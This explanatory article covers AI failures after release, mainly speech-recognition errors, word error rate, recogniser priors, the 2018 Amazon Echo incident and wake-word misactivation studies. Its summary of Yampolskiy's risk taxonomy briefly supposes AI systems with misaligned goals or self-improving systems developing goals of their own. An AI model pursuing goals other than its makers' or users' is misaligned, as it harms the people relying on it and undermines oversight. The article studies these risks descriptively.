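# Failures of AI systems after release: undetected bugs and misunderstood language

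## Failures after release: terms and background

A post-deployment failure is wrong behaviour by an AI system in real use, after its developer has released it. Even systems that passed their developers' tests can fail this way. Some failures are caused by a programming mistake, or bug, that nobody found before release. Others occur when a system that accepts instructions in human language interprets them in a way the speaker did not intend.

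Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, list an example of a bug in which an iPhone fault let people listen in on others through the video-calling service FaceTime. They concede that some of their cases look like ordinary software failures, but include them because the same thing could go wrong in AI. A system can also fail by mishearing a command, as when a cook asks a smart speaker for a fifteen-minute timer, the speaker sets fifty minutes, and dinner burns. A programmer can find and correct the FaceTime mistake, but the timer error may not come from a faulty line of code.

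### From defect to failure

Engineers who study dependable computing had terms for describing failures long before current AI. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish between faults (flaws in the system), errors (wrong internal states that faults produce) and failures (wrong behaviour that reaches the user). Laprie writes in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* that a fault becomes an error through activation, and an error becomes a failure through propagation. In its lecture slides, HPI (2014), a German computing institute, calls a fault dormant until it is activated.

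A latent defect is a fault in a released system that has not yet caused wrong behaviour, or that nobody has noticed. The trigger is the input or condition that makes the defect produce wrong behaviour.

Suppose a calendar program repeats a yearly appointment by adding one to the year and keeping the day and month the same. That rule is the latent defect. It works for every date except 29 February, so a tester who tries a few dozen dates will probably see nothing wrong. The trigger is a user entering a yearly appointment on 29 February 2028. The program then stores 29 February 2029, a date that does not exist (the error), and the reminder never appears (the failure). Laprie's chain then starts again, because the failure of one component can cause a fault in another. If a second program orders a prescription whenever the reminder appears, the missing reminder is a fault in its input, even though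 its own code is sound.

The calendar defect is easy to reproduce because the same date triggers it every time. HPI's slides call a permanent fault like this a Bohrbug and an intermittent one a Heisenbug. They also describe the Mandelbug, whose behaviour looks chaotic because it depends on many conditions at once. This makes its trigger hard to find, even after users have complained.

The scheme fits language less well. Scott and Yampolskiy follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in defining failure as a system not performing its "expected function" for a specified time under specified conditions. A calendar has a clear expected function. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, but nobody has written down the right output for every possible sound, and people can disagree about whether the machine erred or the speaker mumbled. The latent defect in such a system is often a tendency,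 learned in training, to prefer one reading over another, and the trigger is an utterance for which that preference is wrong.

### Yampolskiy's table

The pairing of bugs with misheard speech comes from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used timing and cause to classify the ways an AI system can become dangerous, and gave each combination a letter.

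| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | a: someone builds software to do harm | c: designers give the system wrong goals or faulty code | e: people obtain a complete system from an unknown source | g: a self-improving system develops goals of its own |
| **After deployment** | b: a hacker corrupts a safe system | d: undetected bugs, misread commands | f: a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | h: a superhuman system changes itself for the worse |

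Cell d, "by mistake, post-deployment", covers four problems that a system may still have after release. Undetected bugs are programming faults like the calendar one. A design mistake is an error in the plan itself, which the code carries out correctly. A system with misaligned goals pursues something other than what its makers or users want, and one with poorly developed capabilities is not good enough at part of its job, such as telling similar words apart.

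Yampolskiy's example for the cell is a system that misinterprets a spoken command because of coarticulation, segmentation, homophones or double meanings. For instance, "recognize speech using common sense" can sound like "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense". He took the example from the title of a paper by Lieberman and colleagues (2005), *How to wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense*. Lieberman and colleagues called such sound-alike phrases a principal problem in speech recognition. The cell also covers users who give badly considered or conflicting orders, and far more speculative problems, such as a system too intelligent to communicate with people. Yampolskiy offers no case histories or counts for any of these problems. He was most worried about AI that someone makes malevolent on purpose, which is in another column of his table and which he considered the most dangerous type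 and the hardest to defend against.

The two rows also overlap. Yampolskiy defines them by the stage at which a system acquires its undesirable properties, but a bug present at release was introduced earlier, and he also lists simple bugs under cell c. Cell d makes more sense as a record of when the harm appears. He acknowledges that the real situation is not so clear-cut.

### Revisions and objections

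Scott and Yampolskiy later separated these questions. They record the stage at which a failure entered a product's life, from concept through design, development, testing and operation to decommissioning. They also classify mistakes as accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, and negligent if somebody could have. They list the FaceTime bug alongside a case in which an Amazon Alexa device recorded a private conversation and sent it to a random contact. They code both as accidental failures that caused emotional harm to individuals, were preventable with some difficulty and were introduced at the testing stage. The only difference is that the Alexa case is also coded for operation. They admit that their ratings of agency and preventability are partly subjective.

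The table was also the starting point for *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. The team chose Yampolskiy's scheme because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, then tested it on a sample of risks and changed it where it did not work. "Cause" gave the most trouble because coders could not tell how broadly to interpret it. The final version classifies each risk by who or what brings it about (a human, an AI system, or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and when the risk occurs. Yampolskiy had left "deployment" undefined, so the team defined it as use by end users rather than by developers alone.

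The new scheme divides the contents of cell d among several categories. Unintended risks that arise from an AI system after deployment make up 14% of the database, and unintended risks that arise from people after deployment make up another 4%. A separate classification by type of harm puts undetected bugs under "lack of capability or robustness", a heading that 56% of the documents touch on. These figures measure how often authors write about a risk, and Slattery and colleagues say that the database does not capture likelihood or severity.

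*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) makes the most direct criticism of the original table. It calls the table useful but not exhaustive, because the table assumes that a system's creators share one intention. Its counterexample is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and it is hard to say whose mistake that was. The objection matters less for a bug in one company's product, but it applies whenever several companies' systems act on each other's output.

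Yampolskiy's table also has no separate place for two unintentional routes to harm that Hoffmann (2025) identifies, besides AI failures, in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. In the first, the people who work with or supervise the system fail along with it. In the second, using the system in a particular setting does damage as a side effect. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, and checked her categories against another 200 chosen at random. She also treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between pure accident and deliberate act. Slattery and colleagues concede that timing is hard to divide cleanly too, because developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles, and a system can be "after deployment" in one version and "before" it in the next.

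### The stages of a spoken command

A spoken command passes from sound to text, then to meaning, then to action, and each stage has its own ambiguities. Aist, Allen and colleagues (2006), in *Software architectures for incremental understanding of human speech*, described the usual design of their day as a pipeline of this kind, with separate modules for acoustics, syntax, semantics and the speaker's intention. Many newer systems merge some of these modules into one neural network, but the ambiguities remain.

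The difficulty in the sound itself is coarticulation, the change in a speech sound caused by the sounds next to it. The mouth prepares for the next sound before finishing the current one. In quick speech, the "n" in "ten boys" shifts towards an "m" because the lips are already closing for the "b". A word therefore has no single acoustic shape that a speech recogniser could look up.

A system that turns speech into text must decide where each word begins and ends, a task called segmentation. Speakers seldom pause between words, so the same stretch of sound can often be divided in more than one way. *Listen to the Latents* (2026), a study of language models that accept audio as input, gives an example in which the name "van tran" became the single word "ventran". Systems can also confuse homophones, words that sound alike but differ in meaning. In another of the study's samples, a speaker spelled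 out the letters "r s i" and the system wrote "our s i". The study includes these samples to illustrate errors that its own method corrects, so they show that such mistakes still occur but don't measure how common they are.

Correct text can still be ambiguous. According to an opinion piece that Slashdot, a technology news site, reposted in 2018, Google Translate rendered "pen" in "I put the pig in the pen" as *stylo*, the French word for a writing pen, rather than as an animal enclosure. This is one writer's anecdote about the software of its time, but any system that interprets English has to choose between the two meanings.

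At the last stage, a system may have the words and their meaning right but still lack the information it needs to act. "Book a table for Friday" is an underspecified instruction because it leaves out the restaurant, the time and the number of guests, so the system must ask or guess. Typed instructions avoid speech recognition errors but can also be underspecified.

An early mistake is hard to repair later. If the recogniser outputs "fifty" for "fifteen", the next stage receives a well-formed request for a fifty-minute timer, with no obvious sign of the error. This is another example of Laprie's chain, in which the recogniser's failure becomes a fault in the stages that follow.

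### Word error rate

Developers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They take a transcript that a person has made of the recording, line it up with the recogniser's output, and count the differences:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words spoken.

If a speaker says "recognize speech" and the output is "wreck a nice beach", N is 2 because two words were spoken. The alignment with the fewest errors has two substitutions and two insertions, which gives (2 + 0 + 2) / 2, or 200%. The rate can exceed 100% because nothing limits the number of words a recogniser may insert. "Ventran" for "van tran" is one substitution and one deletion, which gives 2/13, or about 15%, in the 13-word sentence where it occurred.

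A weakness of WER is that it counts every error equally. The sentence with "our s i" has 26 words and a second error, a stray "a" before "slightly". Each error adds 1/26 to the score, although the first spoils an abbreviation and the second would bother nobody. This can be serious in medicine. If a recogniser's only error in a 1,000-word medical note is writing "fifty" for "fifteen", its WER is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If the number was a dose, the dose in the note is now more than three times the intended amount. A note of the same length whose only errors are ten missing instances of "the" has a WER of 1%, which is ten times worse.

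The choice of speakers affects the score too. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) collected speeches by trained debaters and litigators. Each candidate recorded three samples, and the organisers accepted only people whose speech the recogniser transcribed with a WER below 10%. That is a sensible way to get clean recordings, but a low WER on them is weak evidence of how well the recogniser will transcribe an unscreened speaker who mumbles in a noisy room.

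Weighting the types of error differently does not help much. In 1990 the speech researcher M. J. Hunt proposed counting deletions and insertions at half value, which lowers the error rate for "wreck a nice beach" to 150% but leaves the rate for the wrong dose at 0.1%. A hospital that wants to know how often its recogniser gets doses wrong has to count dose errors separately.

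## "Recognize speech" heard as "wreck a nice beach"

A recogniser that outputs "wreck a nice beach" for "recognize speech" has a word error rate of 200%, yet it gets nearly every sound right. Linguists count speech sounds in phonemes, the smallest units that distinguish one word from another, such as the "p" and "b" in "pat" and "bat". In careful American speech, "recognize speech" has twelve phonemes and "wreck a nice beach" has ten.

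| "Recognize speech" | "Wreck a nice beach" | In fast speech |
|---|---|---|
| r, e, k | r, e, k | the same |
| uh | uh | the same |
| g | (nothing) | the same if the speaker drops the "g" |
| n, eye | n, eye | nearly the same |
| z, s | s | one hiss, slightly longer in "recognize speech" |
| p | b | very close |
| ee, ch | ee, ch | the same |

"Wreck a nice beach" omits the "g" and the "z" of "recognize speech" and replaces the "p" with "b". That is three errors in the reference phrase's twelve phonemes, or 25%.

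Fast speech weakens all three differences. Many people drop the "g" in "recognize" when they talk quickly. In a comment on *Wrecking a nice beach*, a 2014 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one British reader wrote that he always keeps the "g" and was slow to get the joke, so the phrase is more ambiguous from some speakers than from others. The "z" changes because of coarticulation. The vocal cords vibrate for "z" but not for "s", and when the two meet, speakers tend to stop the vibration early, which leaves a single hiss. English speakers release a puff of air after "p" at the start of a word but not when it follows an "s", and without the puff it sounds much like "b". Another reader pointed out that "wreck a nice peach" makes a worse pun, because the "p" in "peach" is pronounced with the puff.

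Small cues still distinguish the two phrases. The hiss and the vowel before it both last a little longer in "recognize speech", but these differences vary with how fast a person talks.

Pauses don't reliably show where words begin and end either. Speakers produce a phrase in one continuous movement, and the brief silences in it come mostly from consonants. To say "p" or "b", a speaker closes the lips, which briefly cuts off almost all sound. In "recognize speech" that silence falls inside "speech", and there is none between the two words because the hiss continues from one into the next. In "wreck a nice beach" the silence falls between "nice" and "beach". A program that cut the recording at every silence would therefore separate "nice" from "beach" correctly but split "speech" in two.

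People who know a language well rarely notice that the gaps between words are missing, but learners do. A reader of the same post used to speak at international conferences, where he habitually separated his words. A Hungarian colleague told him that he could follow those talks but not the BBC World Service.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase seems to have begun with people mishearing a machine. According to Language Log, its likely source is Manfred Schroeder, a German physicist who joined Bell Labs in 1954 and worked on vocoders, which compress speech into a code and rebuild it at the other end. Schroeder could understand his own vocoder well enough, but its version of "How to recognize speech" sounded like "How to wreck a nice beach".

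The beach may have been partly inspired by Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel *In the First Circle*, which is set in a Soviet prison laboratory where inmates work on coded speech. Solzhenitsyn compares the process to taking a seaside resort apart, packing it into matchboxes and rebuilding it somewhere else. Schroeder knew the book and connected it with his phrase in conversation in the mid-1970s. The attribution rests on such recollections. The dates are consistent with a link, since the novel first appeared in English in 1968 and the earliest printed use of the phrase that anyone in the discussion could find is in a 1973 conference paper by N. Rex Dixon.

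Dixon was already using the phrase to argue that, with a large enough vocabulary, even long, common words always sound like something else. He was responding to a strategy of the time, which was to scan speech for words such as "recognize" and "relationship" on the theory that nothing else sounds like them. His counterexamples were "wreck a nice" and "real Asian ship". He added that the surrounding words may not help until one looks quite far away. For example, "It became apparent that the real Asian ship was not very good" is grammatical.

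Schroeder's error also shows that human listeners use expectation. According to the blog, engineers often overrate their own synthetic speech because they know the words in advance. Speech engineers later built a similar use of expectation into recognisers.

### How a classical recogniser chooses

For several decades the standard recogniser treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker has some words in mind, the mouth, the room and the microphone distort them, and the recogniser has to work back from the sound to the words. If A is the sound and W a possible sequence of words, the recogniser should pick the W that is most probable given A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, turns that into quantities that engineers can estimate:

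P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

The sound is the same whichever words the recogniser considers, so P(A) has no effect on the ranking. What remains is to choose the W that maximises

P(A|W) × P(W)

P(A|W), the acoustic score, is how likely those words are to produce that sound. Developers estimate it from transcribed recordings. P(W), the prior, is the probability that somebody would say those words, regardless of the recording. It comes from a language model, which developers of classical systems built largely by counting how often words follow each other in a large body of text.

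Suppose a mumbled recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognize speech". The choice between them then depends on the prior probability of each phrase, which varies with what people are talking about.

| | "Recognize speech" | "Wreck a nice beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic score | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Prior in general conversation | 0.0000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Score × prior | 0.00000003 | 0.00000000036 |
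| Prior in talk of an oil spill | 0.00000001 | 0.00000002 |
| Score × prior | 0.000000003 | 0.0000000072 |

In general conversation, the odds are about 83 to 1 in favour of "recognize speech", even though the sound is a better match for "wreck a nice beach". When the same recording is heard in a conversation about an oil spill, the odds are 2.4 to 1 in favour of "wreck a nice beach".

A recogniser gets "wreck a nice beach" only if its prior changes with the subject, and classical priors mostly did not. The trigram model, a common design, estimated each word's probability from the two words before it. In "wreck a nice beach", it would score "beach" on how often that word follows "a nice". A mention of an oil spill two sentences earlier, the kind of distant context Dixon worried about, would not affect that score, so the recogniser would keep using the general prior and output "recognize speech".

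The general prior is still worth having. Suppose people say "recognize speech" a hundred times for every time they say "wreck a nice beach", and every recording gives the acoustic scores in the table. A recogniser that went by sound alone would output "wreck a nice beach" every time and get 100 utterances out of 101 wrong. With the general prior, it gets one wrong. But anyone who does say "wreck a nice beach" will get the wrong transcript every time, unless the sound favours those words by more than 100 to 1. A prior like this removes common errors but creates rare ones for people who say something unusual. This makes it a latent defect, which the conversation about the oil spill triggers.

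### Lieberman's common-sense filter

In 2005 Henry Lieberman, Alexander Faaborg, Waseem Daher and José Espinosa tried to improve the prior with facts about the world. Dictation programs of the time produced a weighted list of candidate transcripts and printed the top one. If it was wrong, the user had to open the list and find the right one, a step Lieberman and colleagues blamed for much of the frustration of using such programs.

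Their method reordered the recogniser's list of candidates without changing the recogniser itself. It compared each candidate with a semantic network, a web of linked concepts derived from about 700,000 statements about everyday life, and moved implausible candidates down. In their example "my bicycle has a squeaky brake", "brake" and "break" sound identical, so the acoustic score can't distinguish them, but the network contains the fact that bicycles have brakes. The MIT Media Lab, where the group worked, described the aim as improving later predictions by using what the speaker had already said, which is context of the kind a trigram model discards.

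Lieberman and colleagues report that the filter often removed candidates that made no sense. Its performance depended on the facts it drew on. *Beating Common Sense into Interactive Applications* (2004), published a year earlier by Lieberman, Liu and colleagues, explains that more than 15,000 volunteers had contributed these statements over the web. Coverage was still sparse compared with what any person knows, and inference from the statements was unreliable because everyday facts are vague and have exceptions. All the applications the paper describes were early prototypes. The closest to dictation was a phone keyboard that used the same kind of network to complete half-typed words. In that prototype, common sense alone did about as well as ordinary word frequencies, or slightly better.

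A store of typical facts is another prior, with the same weakness as the trigram model: it lowers the score of a strange sentence even when somebody said it. The group responded by using common sense only where a mistake does little harm, a property they called "fail-soft". If the filter puts the right transcript third on a list, the user can still pick it, but not if a voice assistant acts immediately on the top candidate.

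Large language models have since replaced hand-collected facts in this role. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025), for example, describes a correction method for assistants that guide people through cooking and home improvement. It ranks the recogniser's candidates by how well they fit the conversation in wording and meaning, and it ranks items from the conversation by how closely they match the candidates in sound. If the recogniser outputs "time" and the recipe includes "thyme", the method can draw on the recipe for a word that matches the sound and fits the context.

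In tests with real users, the method raised recall, the share of recognition errors it corrected, by 34%. Precision, the share of its corrections that were right, stayed the same. When a correction worked, users rated the conversation 0.8 to 1 point higher on a five-point scale. These results are good, but recipes are an unusually easy setting because they list most of the words the cook is likely to say.

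### End-to-end recognisers and speech language models

Many newer recognisers have no separate acoustic score and prior. Developers train one neural network, called an end-to-end recogniser, on recordings paired with transcripts, and the network outputs the text piece by piece. For a text of three words, the probability it assigns is

P(W|A) = P(w₁|A) × P(w₂|w₁, A) × P(w₃|w₁, w₂, A)

Each word depends on the sound and on all the words already in the transcript, so the window is far longer than a trigram's. The prior is now part of the same network that processes the sound, so an engineer can't simply replace it with one for oil spills. To build a speech language model, developers take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and extend it to accept audio, so it starts with a detailed record of which words usually go together.

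*Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (Sailor, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a correct transcript comes from the sound of each word. The researchers took 8,927 utterances from TED talks, meetings and audiobooks and replaced the sound of one word or short phrase in each with silence. They then gave the model the correct preceding words and compared the probability it assigned to the missing word or phrase with and without the sound. For example, if the probability of "speech" was 0.90 with the sound and 0.60 without it, the sound raised the probability by a factor of 1.5. Sailor and colleagues count any factor up to two as a low contribution.

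The test covered six systems: four specialised recognisers and two general-purpose speech language models. The table shows the results, averaged over the three collections, for single words that the system had transcribed correctly from the intact recording.

| System | Correct words with a low contribution from their own sound | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next (general-purpose) | 33.1% | 6.5% |
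| Qwen3-ASR | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper-v3 | 36.4% | 9.8% |
| Voxtral Small (general-purpose) | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 48.7% | 8.1% |

So a third to a half of the words these systems got right kept at least half their probability after their own sound was removed. Sailor and colleagues also sorted these words by how much the sound contributed and let the systems transcribe the silenced recordings freely. In the fifth where sound contributed least, the right word still appeared 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with about 1% in the fifth where it contributed most.

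Word error rate does not predict this. Granite Speech had the fewest errors of the six systems but one of the two highest shares of low-contribution words. Across all the systems and collections, the two measures had almost no rank correlation (0.03). In this small sample, the general-purpose models did not depend least on the sound, although their training on large amounts of text might suggest that they would. The six systems differ in too many other ways to say why.

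Sailor and colleagues caution that a low contribution doesn't prove that the word came from textual context alone. Another possible explanation is coarticulation, in which neighbouring sounds carry traces of the missing word. The test also removed evidence rather than contradicting it. People often fill in a word that a cough has covered, and this is useful. The beach problem arises when the speaker clearly says one thing and the context favours another, and replacing a word with silence can't reproduce that conflict. The results do establish that the prior in current systems is strong enough to supply many words almost unaided. In the most serious version of the problem, a recogniser produces whole sentences that nobody said.

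None of these figures isolates homophone errors, because an overall error rate mixes them with every other kind of mistake.

### What context can and cannot settle

In principle, homophones are the easy case, because the words around them usually point to one spelling. Will Styler, a linguist at the University of California San Diego, dictated most of a lecture on the subject and left the errors in. *The problem is with speech recognition* gives "He used lye to make soap" as a sentence that anyone can spell correctly from its meaning. Styler's software produced "Use lie to make so". Context only helps if the recogniser gets enough of it right, and here the software also got "soap" wrong, the word that would have settled the spelling of "lye".

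Misheard names and foreign words are harder to correct, because context can expose the error without supplying the right words. Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda* (2019) examines YouTube's automatic captions for a lecture by the speech researcher Michael Picheny. In a passage where he introduces his two thesis advisors, the captions turn Nat Durlach into "NAT direct". The blog counts two wrong words out of 41 in that passage, a word error rate of 4.9%, which it calls excellent. Any reader can tell that "NAT direct" is wrong because the sentence should name a person, but nobody could work out "Durlach" from it. The captions also turn the lecture's Turkish title, *Konuşma Tanıma*, into "canoe schemata nama". Picheny says that the words are Turkish, so English words are clearly a mistake, but only someone who knows Turkish can correct them.

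Some errors don't look wrong because the resulting command makes sense. If a voice assistant transcribes "call Nguyen" as "call Newman", it calls the wrong person. Similarly, "fifteen" and "fifty" are both normal lengths for a timer. In the formula, the two priors are about equal, so the choice depends entirely on the acoustic scores, which are also close. A better language model therefore can't help much.

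Classical recognisers also struggled with unfamiliar names because they could only output words in their dictionary. Any other word, such as "Durlach", had a prior of zero, so its score was zero however clearly a person pronounced it, and the recogniser chose a familiar word instead. Newer systems usually build words from smaller pieces, which gives a rare name a low probability rather than zero, but they may still choose a common word. In Styler's example, a message about a reference check for Eliza Kolmanovsky, Apple's Siri changed her name to "Eliza colonoscopy".

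The practical remedy is to give the recogniser information that the sentence doesn't contain. A phone can raise the probability of names in its owner's address book, and a company can supply a list of product names or medical terms. This works as long as the list has the right entry, but it can also cause errors. If "Newman" is in the address book and "Nguyen" isn't, raising the probability of "Newman" makes the recogniser more likely to transcribe "Nguyen" as "Newman".

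An error in a name or address can also defeat the purpose of a message. Language Log's *Sleepless in Samsung?* describes a voicemail inviting people with insomnia to join a study. Google's transcript had a word error rate in the low single digits, but it turned "sleepless in philly" in the web address into "samsung". Anyone who relied on the transcript would have gone to an electronics company's website. A careful reader might suspect an error, but would have to play the recording to find the right address.

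### Differences between speakers

The acoustic score depends on whose recordings the developers used. Styler calls variation between speakers the biggest problem in speech recognition, and he notes that a system trained on people reading aloud in a sound booth will work best on that kind of speech. Children's speech is especially difficult because they have high voices, small vocal tracts and unpractised pronunciation. Systems also have trouble, though less, with adults whose accents are rare in the training data.

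The prior is also more likely to cause errors when the acoustic model is weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior favours "recognize speech" by 100 to 1, and that two people using the same software and language model say "wreck a nice beach" equally clearly. The first has an accent that is common in the training data, so the acoustic model favours the right words by 500 to 1 and the correct transcript wins by 5 to 1. The second has an accent that is rare in the training data, so the acoustic model favours the right words by only 20 to 1 and "recognize speech" wins by 5 to 1.

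The best-known measurement of such a gap is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, which Allison Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. They also compared identical phrases spoken by both groups, to test whether the gap came from words and grammar that were rare in the language models' training data. The gap was just as large. Because the prior is the same for identical words, this result points to the acoustic models as the cause.

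More varied recordings should therefore narrow the gap. A reader of Language Log complained in 2019 that call-centre software routinely misheard card numbers from callers in the South, Texas and Hispanic areas. The blog's reply was that a few million training examples ought to fix that, and that if the problem persisted, either nobody cared enough to fix it or something else, such as background noise, was to blame. The complaint is an anecdote, but the reply is plausible for reading out numbers, a narrow task that is easier to cover with training examples than open conversation.

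The 2020 figures come from systems that are now several generations old, so they can't be used to estimate the gap in 2026. Overall error rates have become low on some material. The six systems that Sailor and colleagues tested averaged 4.1% on audiobooks and 4.8% on TED talks, but 14.1% on meetings, where people speak more casually. Each average covers a whole collection of recordings, so a low one can hide a large difference between groups of speakers. If nine-tenths of the words in a test came from people with an error rate of 4%, and the rest from people with a rate of 20%, the overall rate would be 5.6%.

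## The Echo speaker that sent a private conversation to a contact

In the errors described so far, a person was speaking to the machine, but a home voice assistant also picks up speech not meant for it. In May 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, reported that their Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the assistant Alexa, had recorded one of their conversations and sent it to someone they knew. This is the Alexa case that Scott and Yampolskiy coded as an accidental failure.

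The couple had been talking about hardwood floors. According to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, one of the husband's employees phoned from Seattle to say he had received the recording, and told the couple to unplug their devices. They had one in each room to control heating, lights and security. Hessler (2018), in *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation*, dates the first television report to Wednesday 23 May, about two weeks after the call, and Amazon's explanation to the next day. In that explanation, Amazon described four misinterpretations in a row.

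| What the Echo took the background talk for | What it did next |
|---|---|
| The wake word "Alexa" | Started listening for a command |
| A "send message" request | Asked aloud "To whom?" |
| A name in the customer's contact list | Said the name aloud and asked if it was right |
| The answer "right" | Sent the recording |

Amazon called this string of events unlikely and said it was evaluating ways to make it "even less likely". Its explanation involves misheard speech rather than faulty code. The latent defect was the software's tendency to mistake ordinary speech for commands, and the trigger was a conversation that happened to sound like four commands in the right order. Hessler mentions a different kind of fault from the year before, when a glitch allowed some Google Home Mini speakers to record constantly without being activated. A company can remove such a glitch completely, but it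 can only reduce how often its software mishears commands.

### Why the spoken confirmation failed

The Echo in Portland asked two questions before it sent anything. Such questions can catch an earlier mistake, but only if the user hears them and the system interprets the replies correctly, and neither happened in this case.

The couple did not know that the Echo was listening, so they did not realise it was asking them questions. Amazon said that Alexa spoke aloud, but its statement does not explain why nobody noticed. When the Echo asked "To whom?", it treated the next piece of conversation as the reply, whereas a person who heard a remark about floorboards would realise that nobody was answering.

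That reply went through the same recogniser that had made the earlier errors. Asking again helps most when the second check can't fail for the same reasons as the first. Here, the unrelated conversation near the Echo that caused the first error continued through every later step.

The questions may have made the later errors more likely. After a system asks "To whom?", the likely answers are the names in the contact list, so a sensible recogniser raises their prior probability. After a question that ends in "right?", the likely answers are "right", "yes" and "no". With so few candidates, the recogniser can accept one that is a fairly poor match in sound. Spoken dialogue systems commonly work this way, though Amazon did not give this much detail in its statement.

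A hypothetical example shows how much this can weaken a confirmation. Suppose the final question stops 99 out of 100 messages to the wrong person when the owner is listening. If nobody is listening, and one stretch of chat in five contains something the recogniser accepts as "right", 20 out of 100 get through instead of one. A tester who gave the feature only real commands would never see this higher failure rate.

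A tap on a phone screen would have been a better check here, because background talk cannot produce one. The question of when a system should interrupt its user is a wider design issue.

### Wake words and thresholds

The Echo had to wake up before the chain of events could start. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist quoted by WHYY, explains that the device stores about a second of sound at a time and constantly replaces it. When it detects a sound that it classifies as its wake word, a blue light comes on and it starts sending audio to Amazon's computers.

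A typical detector scores each short stretch of sound for how closely it resembles the wake word, and the device wakes if the score is above a threshold. No threshold separates real calls from other sounds perfectly, because their scores overlap. A mumbled "Alexa" from the next room may score lower than a clear "I messed up" beside the device. Raising the threshold therefore reduces misactivations, in which the device starts listening although nobody said the wake word, but also makes it miss more real calls.

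Misactivations are hard to eliminate because the detector has so many chances to make one. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, puts the number of decisions about whether to wake at about 2.4 million per device per month, or nearly one a second. About one in a million is a false wake, which amounts to 2.4 a month. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would cause 240 misactivations a month.

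The next table uses the court's number of decisions, but the rest is invented. It assumes a household that calls its speaker 300 times a month.

| Threshold | Missed calls per month | Misactivations per month |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 24 |
| Medium | 12 | 2.4 |
| High | 45 | 0.24 |

Raising the threshold from medium to high prevents about two misactivations a month but causes 33 missed calls. A company also has a commercial reason not to set the threshold too high, since the owner notices every missed call but may not notice a misactivation.

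### Dubois and colleagues' test with television

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) published the best-known public measurement of misactivations in *When Speakers Are All Ears*. They tested seven smart speakers: a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke with Microsoft's Cortana, and two second-generation and two third-generation Amazon Echo Dots. They tested both Echo Dot generations with all four wake words that Amazon lets users choose from ("Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer").

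The researchers put the speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows, about 1.06 million words, at what they judged to be casual conversation volume. They played everything twice in Boston and twice in London, 536 hours in total. The Invoke was only in the American set. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up. If the subtitles from around that moment did not contain the wake word, the researchers counted a misactivation.

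The highest misactivation rates in the paper by Dubois and colleagues are 0.95 an hour and 1.43 per 10,000 words. Both come from the second-generation Echo Dot, with the wake word "Echo", during *Riverdale*. The researchers played about 70,000 words of that show, so these rates are based on about ten misactivations. The project's website attributes the 0.95 figure to the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*, but the table in the paper gives that device a maximum of 0.60, during *The Big Bang Theory*.

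Averages over all 12 shows are much lower, even for the three devices that misactivated most.

| Device and wake word | Distinct misactivations | Per hour of the 134 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Invoke, "Cortana" | 54 | 0.40 |
| Echo Dot, second generation, "Echo" | 53 | 0.40 |
| HomePod, "Hey Siri" | 51 | 0.38 |

These rates also combine two playings. Dubois and colleagues counted a misactivation once whether it occurred in the first playing, the second or both. For a single playing, the Invoke's average is therefore between 0.20 and 0.40 an hour, and the *Riverdale* peak is between about 0.48 and 0.95. But the researchers could not rule out that they had missed some misactivations, and they describe their results as a lower bound on the exposure of private speech.

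The rate of misactivation also depends on the wake word. Echo Dots set to "Alexa", the wake word in Amazon's account of the Portland case, were among the devices that misactivated least. Their highest rate on any show was 0.38 misactivations an hour for the second generation and 0.18 for the third.

The same audio often gave different results when replayed. The researchers played each passage that had caused a misactivation ten more times, or two more times for the Invoke, because a service outage cut its test short. For every device, most misactivations occurred in less than a quarter of the runs, or at most two runs for a passage played 12 times. A minority were consistent, with 20.7% of the Google Home Mini's misactivations and 17.7% of the HomePod's occurring in more than three-quarters of the runs. In the HPI slides' terms, most of these failures behave like Heisenbugs, which are intermittent,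 and a few like Bohrbugs, which are consistent.

Dubois and colleagues suggest two causes. Playing sound through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds slightly different noise each time, which can push a borderline score over the threshold or keep it below. The companies may also have changed their detectors between runs. The Echo Dots in particular activated by mistake less often in the later runs, perhaps because the software had adapted to the voices or the content.

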